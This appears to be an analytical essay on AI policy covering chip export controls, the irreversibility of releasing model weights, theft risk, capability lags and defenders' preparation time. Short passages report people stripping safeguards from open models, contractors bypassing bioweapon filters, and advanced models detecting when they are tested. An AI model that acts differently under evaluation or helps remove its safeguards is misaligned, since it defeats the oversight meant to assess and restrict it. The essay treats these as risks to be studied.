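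On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that these sales totaled $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centers. The halt ends an inflow that was small for Nvidia, but does not affect the chips in Hong Kong.

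ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that the rules still allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. Tracking only H200 shipments would miss this inflow.

Washington has also moved to restrict access to rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centers to avoid the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 H100s. Data centers that already rent out more than this have 90 days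 to get a licence, and those that don't may face restrictions on future chip purchases.

This rule could reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies within months, because existing chips don't have to wear out first. A shipping ban can only slow the growth of that computing power. The rule's effect depends on how many licences the agency grants and whether data centers can hide who their customers are.

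### Caps on totals and on shares

Most export controls limit a flow. The main exception was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It let close allies buy chips freely, kept China and other countries under an arms embargo almost entirely shut out, and limited the amount that countries in between could accumulate.

For most countries in the middle group, the rule capped total imports from 2025 to 2027 at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, not counting certain exempt purchases. Large cloud companies could instead get a general authorization, which required them to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. One purpose was to keep Chinese companies from obtaining through third countries what they could not buy directly.

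An annual limit, a cumulative cap and a share cap allow very different numbers of chips over time. In the table, a country starts with no chips and buys as many as each rule allows. The share cap is 1% of a world total that starts at 20 million chips and grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Rule | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100,000 a year | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
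| At most 300,000 in total | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| At most 1% of the world total | 500,000 | 1.25 million | 3.1 million |

An annual limit lets the stock of chips keep growing unless old chips are retired as fast as new ones arrive. A cumulative cap stops the growth but lets the country buy its whole allowance at once. A share cap keeps the country's relative position fixed while its computing power grows with everyone else's, so it suits a government that wants to stay ahead but not one worried about what a given number of chips can do.

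A cap on cumulative imports also differs somewhat from a cap on the stock, because it excludes chips the country already had or makes itself and still counts imported chips after they wear out.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 caps total shipments of a chip to China at half of all the units of that chip shipped so far to American customers. The American total never falls, so sales made years ago still count toward China's allowance. If the rule compared each year's shipments instead, the allowance would shrink as American buyers moved on to newer chips.

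Caps on stocks come closer to what policy makers care about, but they are harder to enforce. A customs officer can count a shipment, but enforcing a cap on a country's total stock requires knowing what the country already holds. For China, the range of estimates for smuggled chips alone is more than a million H100-equivalents wide. A government may therefore reasonably choose to limit flows even if it understands that the stock is what matters.

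The AI Diffusion Rule was never really tested. Companies had to start complying with most of it by May 15, 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule formally remained in the regulations until the rule of November 19, 2026 removed most of it.

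### Faster domestic production

Critics of export controls argue that the controls will eventually undermine their own purpose. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the money and experience to make more and better chips. The controls also give Beijing a stronger reason to subsidize its own industry. SemiAnalysis compares the American controls to China's exclusion of Google in the 2010s, which was partly meant to foster domestic companies.

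The feedback loop in this argument has a long delay, but it can eventually outweigh the direct effect. Suppose controls keep out a million chips a year, and the protected market lets Chinese makers raise their annual output by an extra 200,000 chips every year. The table shows the effect on China's stock, in thousands of chips, if no chips go out of use.

| Year | Imports lost that year | Extra domestic output that year | Change in stock since the start |
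|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | −800 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 600 | −1,800 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 1,400 | −1,400 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 0 |

China's shortage of chips is greatest in year 5, when the extra output fully replaces the lost imports. A critic looking at annual figures might declare the policy a failure at that point. The stock catches up in year 9, but the total computing done since the controls began doesn't catch up until year 13. Retirement would bring these dates forward, because the chips lost in the early years would have worn out anyway.

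The real delay could be closer to five years or to twenty, depending on what limits Chinese production. Defenders of the controls say the limit is supply rather than demand. Huawei could sell far more chips than it makes, but it is short of memory, and SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Other export controls restrict both the memory and the machines. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't produce such machines itself until after 2030. It expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that the figure could stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If these shortages persist, extra demand will raise the price of Huawei's chips more than it raises the number produced.

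Selling chips to China would also give it computing power immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that three million H200s would provide more than China could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Someone who expects the next few years to be decisive for AI could accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s to deny China those chips now, while someone who expects a long competition has more reason to worry about the feedback.

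But these bottlenecks may not last. Chinese companies are already learning to do some of their work without Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects that for at least the next few years developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. But shutting out Nvidia forces more developers to use the Chinese alternatives, and software improves with use.

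When Washington eased its controls on the H200, China kept most of the chips out to protect its own industry, which complicates both positions. Defenders can take this as a sign that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, so the controls did little to speed it up. Critics can answer that the controls of 2022 and 2023 convinced Beijing it could not depend on American suppliers, and that easing them later did not restore its trust.

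## Released and stolen model weights: copies that cannot be recalled

Unlike chips, model weights do not wear out, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. The copies are therefore a stock with almost no outflow.

Even a large outflow would achieve little, because people can replace the deleted copies from those that remain. Suppose 10,000 people each have a copy of a model and a campaign deletes 99% of the copies, leaving 100. If everyone who still has the model passes on one copy a month, the number doubles monthly and returns to 10,000 in less than seven months. To withdraw the model for good, someone would have to find and delete every copy, including those on offline disks.

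### A leak and a deleted release

In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers, approving requests case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the news site CyberScoop reported that the model was easy to get through torrents. Torrent users download files from one another's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, counts at least one leading model of its time as "irreversibly leaked" and cites this case.

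A developer that withdraws a model within hours of releasing it can be too late to stop copies from spreading. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, then deleted it the same day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model by then and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. The skipped test does not mean that the model was dangerous, but if it had been, deleting the original would not have removed those copies.

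Changing the licence does even less. A law-abiding company may stop using a model when its licence forbids it, but the people a developer worries about most will ignore the licence. Takedowns do make a model harder for casual users to find, which slows the inflow of new copies. Someone who has a copy of one of the largest models may still be unable to run it, because that takes a lot of computing power.

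### Access through a company's servers

Many leading developers keep their weights private and run the model on their own servers, where customers send it requests. The developer can then block a customer, add a safeguard or withdraw the model.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw in 2026 to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody had taken any weights, so these steps ended the contractors' access. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers a series of hackers who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company disrupted the activity in each case.

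Cutting off access doesn't undo earlier misuse. The contractors' route had been open for several weeks before an outsider told Anthropic about it. Users also keep whatever the model has already written for them, and a competitor can use large numbers of answers to train its own model. But the company can still stop the inflow of new answers, which the publisher of an open model cannot do.

A company can publish a model's weights but cannot make them private again. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own models. Tse and colleagues also point out that flaws in open models are harder to repair, because a company can fix a hosted model for every customer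 at once, while a fix for an open model reaches only those who choose to install it.

### Removing safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have modified thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Disabling them often takes little additional training, and only one person needs the skill to do it because others can download the modified model.

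Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, since further training cannot bring back knowledge the model never had, but a user can still give the model the missing information. In its November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the technical protections for open models as immature. A developer therefore has to judge a release by what people could turn the model into, and future methods may make the model capable of more than any test revealed.

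### Fewer releases, more exposure

The number of models developers release each year is a flow, so a fall in it doesn't mean people have access to fewer dangerous capabilities. In this invented example, each model gets a score for how much it would help an attacker.

| Year | Models released that year | Models released so far | Best score that year | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
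| 2 | 6 | 16 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 55 | 60 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 75 | 75 |

Annual releases fall by 90%, yet the total doubles and the best available model gets much better. The last column, which tracks the best model, can rise or stay level but cannot fall. It is usually the column that matters for security, because an attacker who has the best model gains little from the other nineteen.

A large number of releases is therefore not alarming in itself, because a hundred weak models would leave the last column unchanged. Restraint works if it applies to the strongest models, as in year 3, when developers released nothing better than what was already public.

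### The accumulated chance of theft

A second possible error is to judge the risk of theft by the chance in a single year. Suppose ten models are worth stealing, each has a 5% chance of theft every year, and the risks are independent, meaning that one theft makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one theft among n models in t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

where p is the yearly chance for each model. With ten models and five years, all 50 chances must pass without a theft, which has a probability of 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 92%.

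| Period | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 40% |
| 3 years | 14% | 79% |
| 5 years | 23% | 92% |

For a government that wants none of the ten models stolen, the relevant figure is at the bottom right of the table. People who hear "5% a year" and think the risk is small are looking at the figure at the top left.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows for the same ten models over five years.

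| Assumption | Chance of at least one theft | Average number of models stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 5% a year | 92% | 2.3 |
| Any thief who gets one model gets all ten | 23% | 2.3 |
| All ten face 1% a year, or all ten face 9%, with equal probability | 69% | 2.1 |
| Independent risks that start at 5% and halve every year | 63% | 0.9 |

If the models share the same servers, one break-in may expose them all. Thefts then become less likely but much larger, and the average number of stolen models stays the same. The first column is the relevant one for someone who cares mainly about whether a rival gets any leading model, and there correlation helps. If each stolen model does separate damage, correlation makes no difference on average.

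The third assumption describes a different kind of correlation, which arises because nobody knows how good AI companies' security is, and it may be better or worse at all of them than outsiders think. This uncertainty reduces the chance of at least one theft from 92% to 69%, although the average yearly risk is still 5%.

Better security has the most reliable benefit. If the yearly chance of a theft halved every year, the cumulative chance would level off at about 64% instead of approaching certainty. The first year accounts for 40 percentage points of that, so early improvements are worth far more than late ones.

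The 5% is an assumption, and past leaks do not provide a measured rate to replace it. Meta had sent LLaMA to outside researchers, so that leak is little evidence of how secure weights are on a company's guarded servers. Some thefts may also go undetected. Even if every theft were detected, ten models, each with a 5% yearly risk of theft, would go three years without one about a fifth of the time, so a clean record of that length would be weak evidence of good security.

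A theft usually gives fewer people access to a model than a release does. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself. Such a theft matters much less than publication if a policy is meant to keep AI from criminals, but it may matter just as much if the policy is meant to preserve a lead over that government.

### Years needed to secure weights

RAND proposes five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers a company could probably stop.

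| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the necessary measures could take years. A company also has to protect every copy of the weights, because a thief can steal whichever one is least secure.

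By December 2026 the leading companies were still far from the top of the scale. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in August Anthropic itself had said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attacks, and that no other leading developer's did either.

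Companies cannot quickly add the missing protections. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard from a task force that began work in March 2025 and hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft starts with the measures that take longest, such as secure buildings, specialised hardware and a staff-vetting programme. AI chips, for example, need security features that take years to develop, so companies have to approach chipmakers while the chips are still being designed. Once those preparations are complete, the task force wants a company to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

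This is a supply line like the ones for chips and data centers. To see how much risk the delay adds, suppose again that ten models each face an independent 5% chance of theft a year, and that better security would cut that chance to 0.5%.

| When the better security is ready | Chance of at least one theft in five years |
|---|---|
| At the start | 22% |
| After three years | 81% |
| Never | 92% |

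A company that begins a three-year project only when the threat becomes urgent will lack most of the protection during the period it is worried about. The upgrade also cannot recover weights that have already been stolen. It is still worth having, because it reduces the chance of a theft in the last two years from 64% to 10%, and by then the company will probably have more capable models to protect.

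One reason for the slow pace is that isolating systems and restricting staff access could delay both companies' research, as Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, acknowledges. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a company bears the cost of extra security while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and that SL5 requires help that only governments can give, such as counterintelligence. A company may therefore understand the accumulated risk and still spend too little on reducing it.

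### The argument for keeping options open

Unlike the theft of a model, its publication happens only if and when the developer chooses. Economists have studied irreversible choices of this kind since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed projects such as building on unspoilt land. A planner who preserves the land this year can still build on it next year, but building cannot be undone. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that if the planner expects to learn more about the land's value, a positive expected benefit is not enough to justify building now. Waiting has an additional value, often called option value, because the planner can use the new information.

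Applied to model weights, the argument runs as follows:

1. A developer can publish its weights later, but cannot recall them once they are public.
2. The developer does not know how much harm the release would cause.
3. By waiting, it will learn more about that harm.
4. If the model proves dangerous, the developer will keep the weights private.
5. Therefore, the developer should publish now only if that is better than waiting and then deciding.

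Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model is safe and would bring benefits worth 20 a year for five years, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and would cause a net loss of 60 a year. After one year the developer finds out which is true. The table compares the developer's choices over the same five years.

| Choice | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +100 | −300 | +20 |
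| Wait a year, then publish only if safe | +80 | 0 | +64 |
| Publish now, if recall were possible after a year | +100 | −60 | +68 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | +80 | −240 | +16 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, but waiting has more than three times as much. The last two rows show that the advantage of waiting depends on the first and third premises. Publishing at once would be slightly better if the developer could recall the model, and the delay would only lower the expected value if the developer learned nothing during the year.

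With these numbers, a developer that weighed only expected benefits against expected harms would publish whenever the chance of danger was below 25%. Counting the value of waiting lowers that limit to about 6%. The argument therefore supports a higher standard of safety rather than a ban, and it does not justify waiting once there is nothing left to learn.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Developers can learn a good deal before a release, for instance by trying to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Z.AI gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then a wider group through its servers, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. But Tse and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less informative. Some uses, good and bad, may also appear only after thousands of people have tried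 a model.

The fourth premise is about incentives. A company that has promised investors an open model may publish it regardless of the test results, which would make waiting for them pointless.

### Added risk

Supporters of open weights reply that the relevant quantity is marginal risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as the increase in risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

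This reply can answer the argument from irreversibility directly. If an equally dangerous model is already public, keeping another one private does not preserve the option of keeping such dangerous models from the public.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, may be an example of a release that added little risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The other open models' similar scores support the case for release, but the closed model's score does not, because OpenAI could still withdraw that model or restrict its use. A single test also cannot show that the added risk was small in every area.

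The reply also has a stock-flow problem when developers apply it to one release at a time. Suppose each new model increases the risk by only 5% over the best model already public. Each release looks harmless by itself, but ten in a row raise the risk by 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. Developers could do this by comparing new models with those that were public on a fixed date.

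Added risk is harder to dismiss from a single developer's viewpoint. If a competitor will publish a similar model next month anyway, holding back delays the release of such a model by only a month. Open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, so this will often be true of models behind the frontier, but it is much less likely to be true of a model that would be the most capable ever published.

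### Fading danger and lost benefits

An old model may also become less dangerous even though its copies cannot be recalled. Software companies can repair the flaws it can find, and defenders can use newer models to protect themselves. In the example above, if the harm from a dangerous model halved every year, the five-year loss would be 116 instead of 300. The expected value of publishing now would rise from 20 to 57, still a little below the 64 from waiting.

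How quickly the danger fades depends on the type of attack. Defenders can fix software within days, but often don't. RAND mentions a break-in at the password company LastPass that began with a flaw whose fix had been available for more than two years. Defenses against biological attacks, such as vaccines and better building ventilation, take much longer to provide.

Newer, better models reduce the danger from released or stolen weights less than it might seem. Attackers who can get a better model can use that instead, and for those who cannot, the old one may still be the best tool available. Attackers can also train the old model further or combine it with newer software, so it can become more dangerous before it becomes less so.

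The third reply is that waiting means forgoing benefits. Open models let researchers study how AI works, hospitals keep patient data on their own computers, and speakers of less common languages adapt a model to their needs. Security teams can use them without depending on a foreign supplier. These benefits also accumulate, because researchers build on each other's results, and losing a year of them, like publishing a file, cannot be undone.

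Like fading danger, this reply doesn't make release reversible, but it changes what is weighed against the irreversibility. In the example, a year's delay loses a fifth of the benefits, and waiting would still be better until the delay lost three-quarters of them. But the example assumes a one-in-five chance of disaster. For the great majority of models, which are far less capable than the best ones, the chance is so small that even a short delay would lose more than it saved.

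### Official positions in 2025 and 2026

Official bodies have generally acknowledged both sides of this trade-off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, says that nobody can recall released weights, but offers the added-risk test as one way to decide which releases are acceptable. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, puts more weight on the benefits and encourages developers to publish open models.

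According to Tse and colleagues, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI considers common risk thresholds urgent but also wants to preserve the benefits of open innovation, while TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, recommends clearer rules on disclosing risks and on prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues themselves would set a lower capability limit for open models than for closed ones and suspend any release that crossed it. If a developer discovers only after publication that its model is too dangerous, their framework offers no way to withdraw it, so they propose strengthening society's defenses instead.

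## The spread of capabilities and the time left to prepare

Publishing or stealing weights gives a capability to people who did not develop it. Writers on AI often call this diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule tried to slow it by limiting chips), but they also use the word for people and firms adopting AI. The first process adds to the stock of developers, governments or criminals who hold a model with a given capability, and the second adds to the stock of people or firms who use AI in their work. A hacking capability could reach every criminal group that wants it within a year, while most hospitals still run their computers as before.

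### How capabilities reach new holders

A capability spreads fastest through an open release, which nobody can reverse. It also spreads when its developer keeps the weights private, because other developers can rediscover the methods. *GLM-5.3*, an Interconnects newsletter article about the Z.ai model of that name, argues that the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match leading American ones is that Z.ai has developed the series since 2021 and is very good at its work.

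Training also gets cheaper. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year and that better algorithms make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective. Together, these cut the cost of training a model to a given level of performance by a factor of 3.9 a year. A model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $26 million a year later and about $110,000 after five years.

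Distillation means training a weaker model to produce answers similar to a stronger model's, often including the reasoning that led to them. This takes much less computation than finding good solutions by trial and error. In May 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to improve a small Alibaba model in this way. According to data from Epoch AI, the improved model scored 61% on a test of difficult science questions, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini eight months earlier. It was small enough to run on a gaming computer.

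A company can prevent distillation by giving outsiders no access to its model. That doesn't stop rediscovery or falling costs, so it only delays the spread of a capability.

### Measured lags

The capability lag is the time a capability takes to spread from a leading model to a wider group. Researchers measure it by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, but they use different criteria for equal performance.

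Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months. It would have averaged six months if they had required the open model's score to be strictly higher than the leading model's.

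CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI finds the abilities that best fit the results and compares them with those of earlier American models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skills using 70 short tasks and attacks on simulated networks.

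| Open models | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best available, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | General | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | General | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | Hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (AISI) | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Hacking | 6–7 months |
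| Models that fit on one gaming chip, August 2025 (Epoch AI) | General | 6–12 months |

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro was only about two months behind, compared with eight months in CAISI's evaluation, which included unpublished tests. Epoch AI also finds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize harder for the public ones, so its four-month estimate may be too low.

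The figure for gaming chips is the oldest and may be out of date. Osman (2026) forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that one such chip will be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. Since GLM-5.2 was already about half a year behind, the total lag would be about two years. This is one practitioner's forecast, but the best open models have become very large, so the lag for home computers could well have grown while the lag for open models in general stayed short.

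### Why a six-month lag may not leave six months

If open models are six months behind leading models, people have six months to prepare for a new capability only if they learn of it as soon as it first appears in a leading model. If it appeared in April, a hospital that hears about it in August has two months left.

The starting date may not be public, because leading companies don't always release their best models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's ability to find and repair software flaws, measures from the first system to reach a given level and estimates that open models followed no more than 10 to 14 months later. That is longer than most of the lags in the table, but the extra months help only defenders who have early access or a warning.

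A capability also arrives gradually. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Despite this much lower average, it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders, but a real attacker can also make repeated attempts.

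The lag also changes over time. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months for models released in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months in an earlier analysis to four. The lag in months depends on how far behind open models are in capability and how fast the leading models are improving. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training. The gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points in early 2026, which is about seven months of progress at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower one. If the leading models speed up and open models stay 8 points behind, defenders have less time even though the gap in points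 hasn't changed.

The lag between release dates also doesn't measure how long any particular attacker is delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes this lag from the time a given attacker needs to find a substitute and the time defenders need to put protections in place. A government that can train its own models may lose no time when a company withholds one, while a small criminal group may need months to get an open model working. Anyone who claims that a restriction gives defenders six more months should therefore be able to say whom it delays.

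### A backlog of software flaws

Preparation is itself a stock, such as repaired software and trained staff, that has to build up before the capability spreads. Suppose a company knows of 1,000 flaws in its software. It fixes 80 a month and finds 30 more, so the backlog shrinks by 50 a month. Clearing the whole backlog would take 20 months. If attackers get a capable open model after eight months, 600 known flaws will still be open. If they get it after four months, 800 will be. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. A delay that long would let the company shrink its backlog by about 25.

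AI can raise both rates. The table assumes that the company adds no new flaws.

| Fixed per month | Found per month | Known flaws open after 8 months | Total fixed in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 600 | 640 |
| 160 | 60 | 200 | 1,280 |
| 160 | 300 | 2,120 | 1,280 |
| 800 | 300 | 0 (cleared in month 2) | 3,400 |

If AI doubles both rates, the backlog shrinks twice as fast. If it doubles fixes but raises discoveries tenfold, the backlog more than doubles.

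Finding a flaw moves it from the stock of unknown flaws to the stock of known ones, so a growing backlog doesn't by itself mean the software is getting worse. In the second and third rows, the company removes the same number of flaws and its software ends up equally sound, although the backlog in the third row is more than ten times as large. The long list does carry a risk, since somebody could steal it. It is also a warning about what attackers with a similar model would find.

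Something like the third row happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic began giving about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview so they could search for flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, report and fix them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays that by May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of 97 fixes. By September, according to the security company VulnCheck, 202 flaws had been fixed and another 2,096 had been reported but were not known to be fixed. Fixes had doubled in four months, but the number of reported, unfixed flaws had grown by about 40%.

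More than 20,000 other findings had not yet reached the software's maintainers. These findings are a supply line, though some will turn out to be false alarms. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in general to how little detail Anthropic had released and found it odd that so few flaws had been fixed. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling Anthropic.

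Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did much better. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. But Mozilla has a professional security team, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

A fixed software flaw stays dangerous until users install the update. Publishing the fix can increase the danger in the meantime, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. Anthropic found that its models could do much of this work, which used to require scarce experts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that the open model GLM-5.3 could do it too, turning Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The software developer jyn therefore says the remaining hard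 part is deploying the fixes. A count of fixed flaws overstates how much safer users are, just as a count of chips sold overstates how many are running.

### The adaptation buffer

If preparing takes 20 months and a capability becomes widely available eight months after it first appears, work has to start a year before it appears. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accounts for this in her idea of an adaptation buffer, which begins when it is clear that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should use this time to strengthen society's defenses, since they can't keep the capability from spreading forever.

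Toner's argument depends on the difference between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A frontier policy, such as tracking who is closest to building the most advanced AI, can concentrate on a few very expensive projects. A policy against terrorism has to stop people from reaching a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

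Such controls can take great effort even without that problem, as the real nuclear regime shows. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University notes that the regime took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that enforcement was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Companies can delay open releases of new capabilities by months or years, and better tests can detect coming capabilities sooner. During the buffer, governments could help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already proposed reducing the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread, as a complement to slowing the spread.

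Critics doubt that the buffer will be long enough, partly because attackers can adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the objection that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Toner concedes much of this. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She adds that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no lag at all.

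Toner thinks defenders can sometimes make up for being slow by using newer models than attackers have. The Firefox and Glasswing figures suggest this works where an organisation has enough people to act on what the model finds.

In the comments on Toner's essay, a reader asks why governments shouldn't slow the leading models down instead, if they can coordinate at all. That would delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability, leaving more time for any preparation that can begin now. But if followers kept going at their old speed, they would catch up, and the lag between a capability's first appearance and its spread would shrink. Whether defenders gained time would depend on how early they could see the threat coming.

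There is little sign so far that attackers have overwhelmed society's defenses. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is only mildly reassuring, because Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 just the month before the second poll. A survey of individuals would also miss many attacks on companies.

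Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### Convergence in the "meek models" paper

Gundlach and colleagues go further than Toner. They argue that the capabilities of "meek" models, which are trained on a small, fixed budget, will converge with those of the richest companies' models even if those companies keep increasing their spending exponentially.

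Their model starts from a scaling law, an equation that relates the computation C used in training to the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove. The rest shrinks as C grows, but each halving takes about 90 times as much computation.

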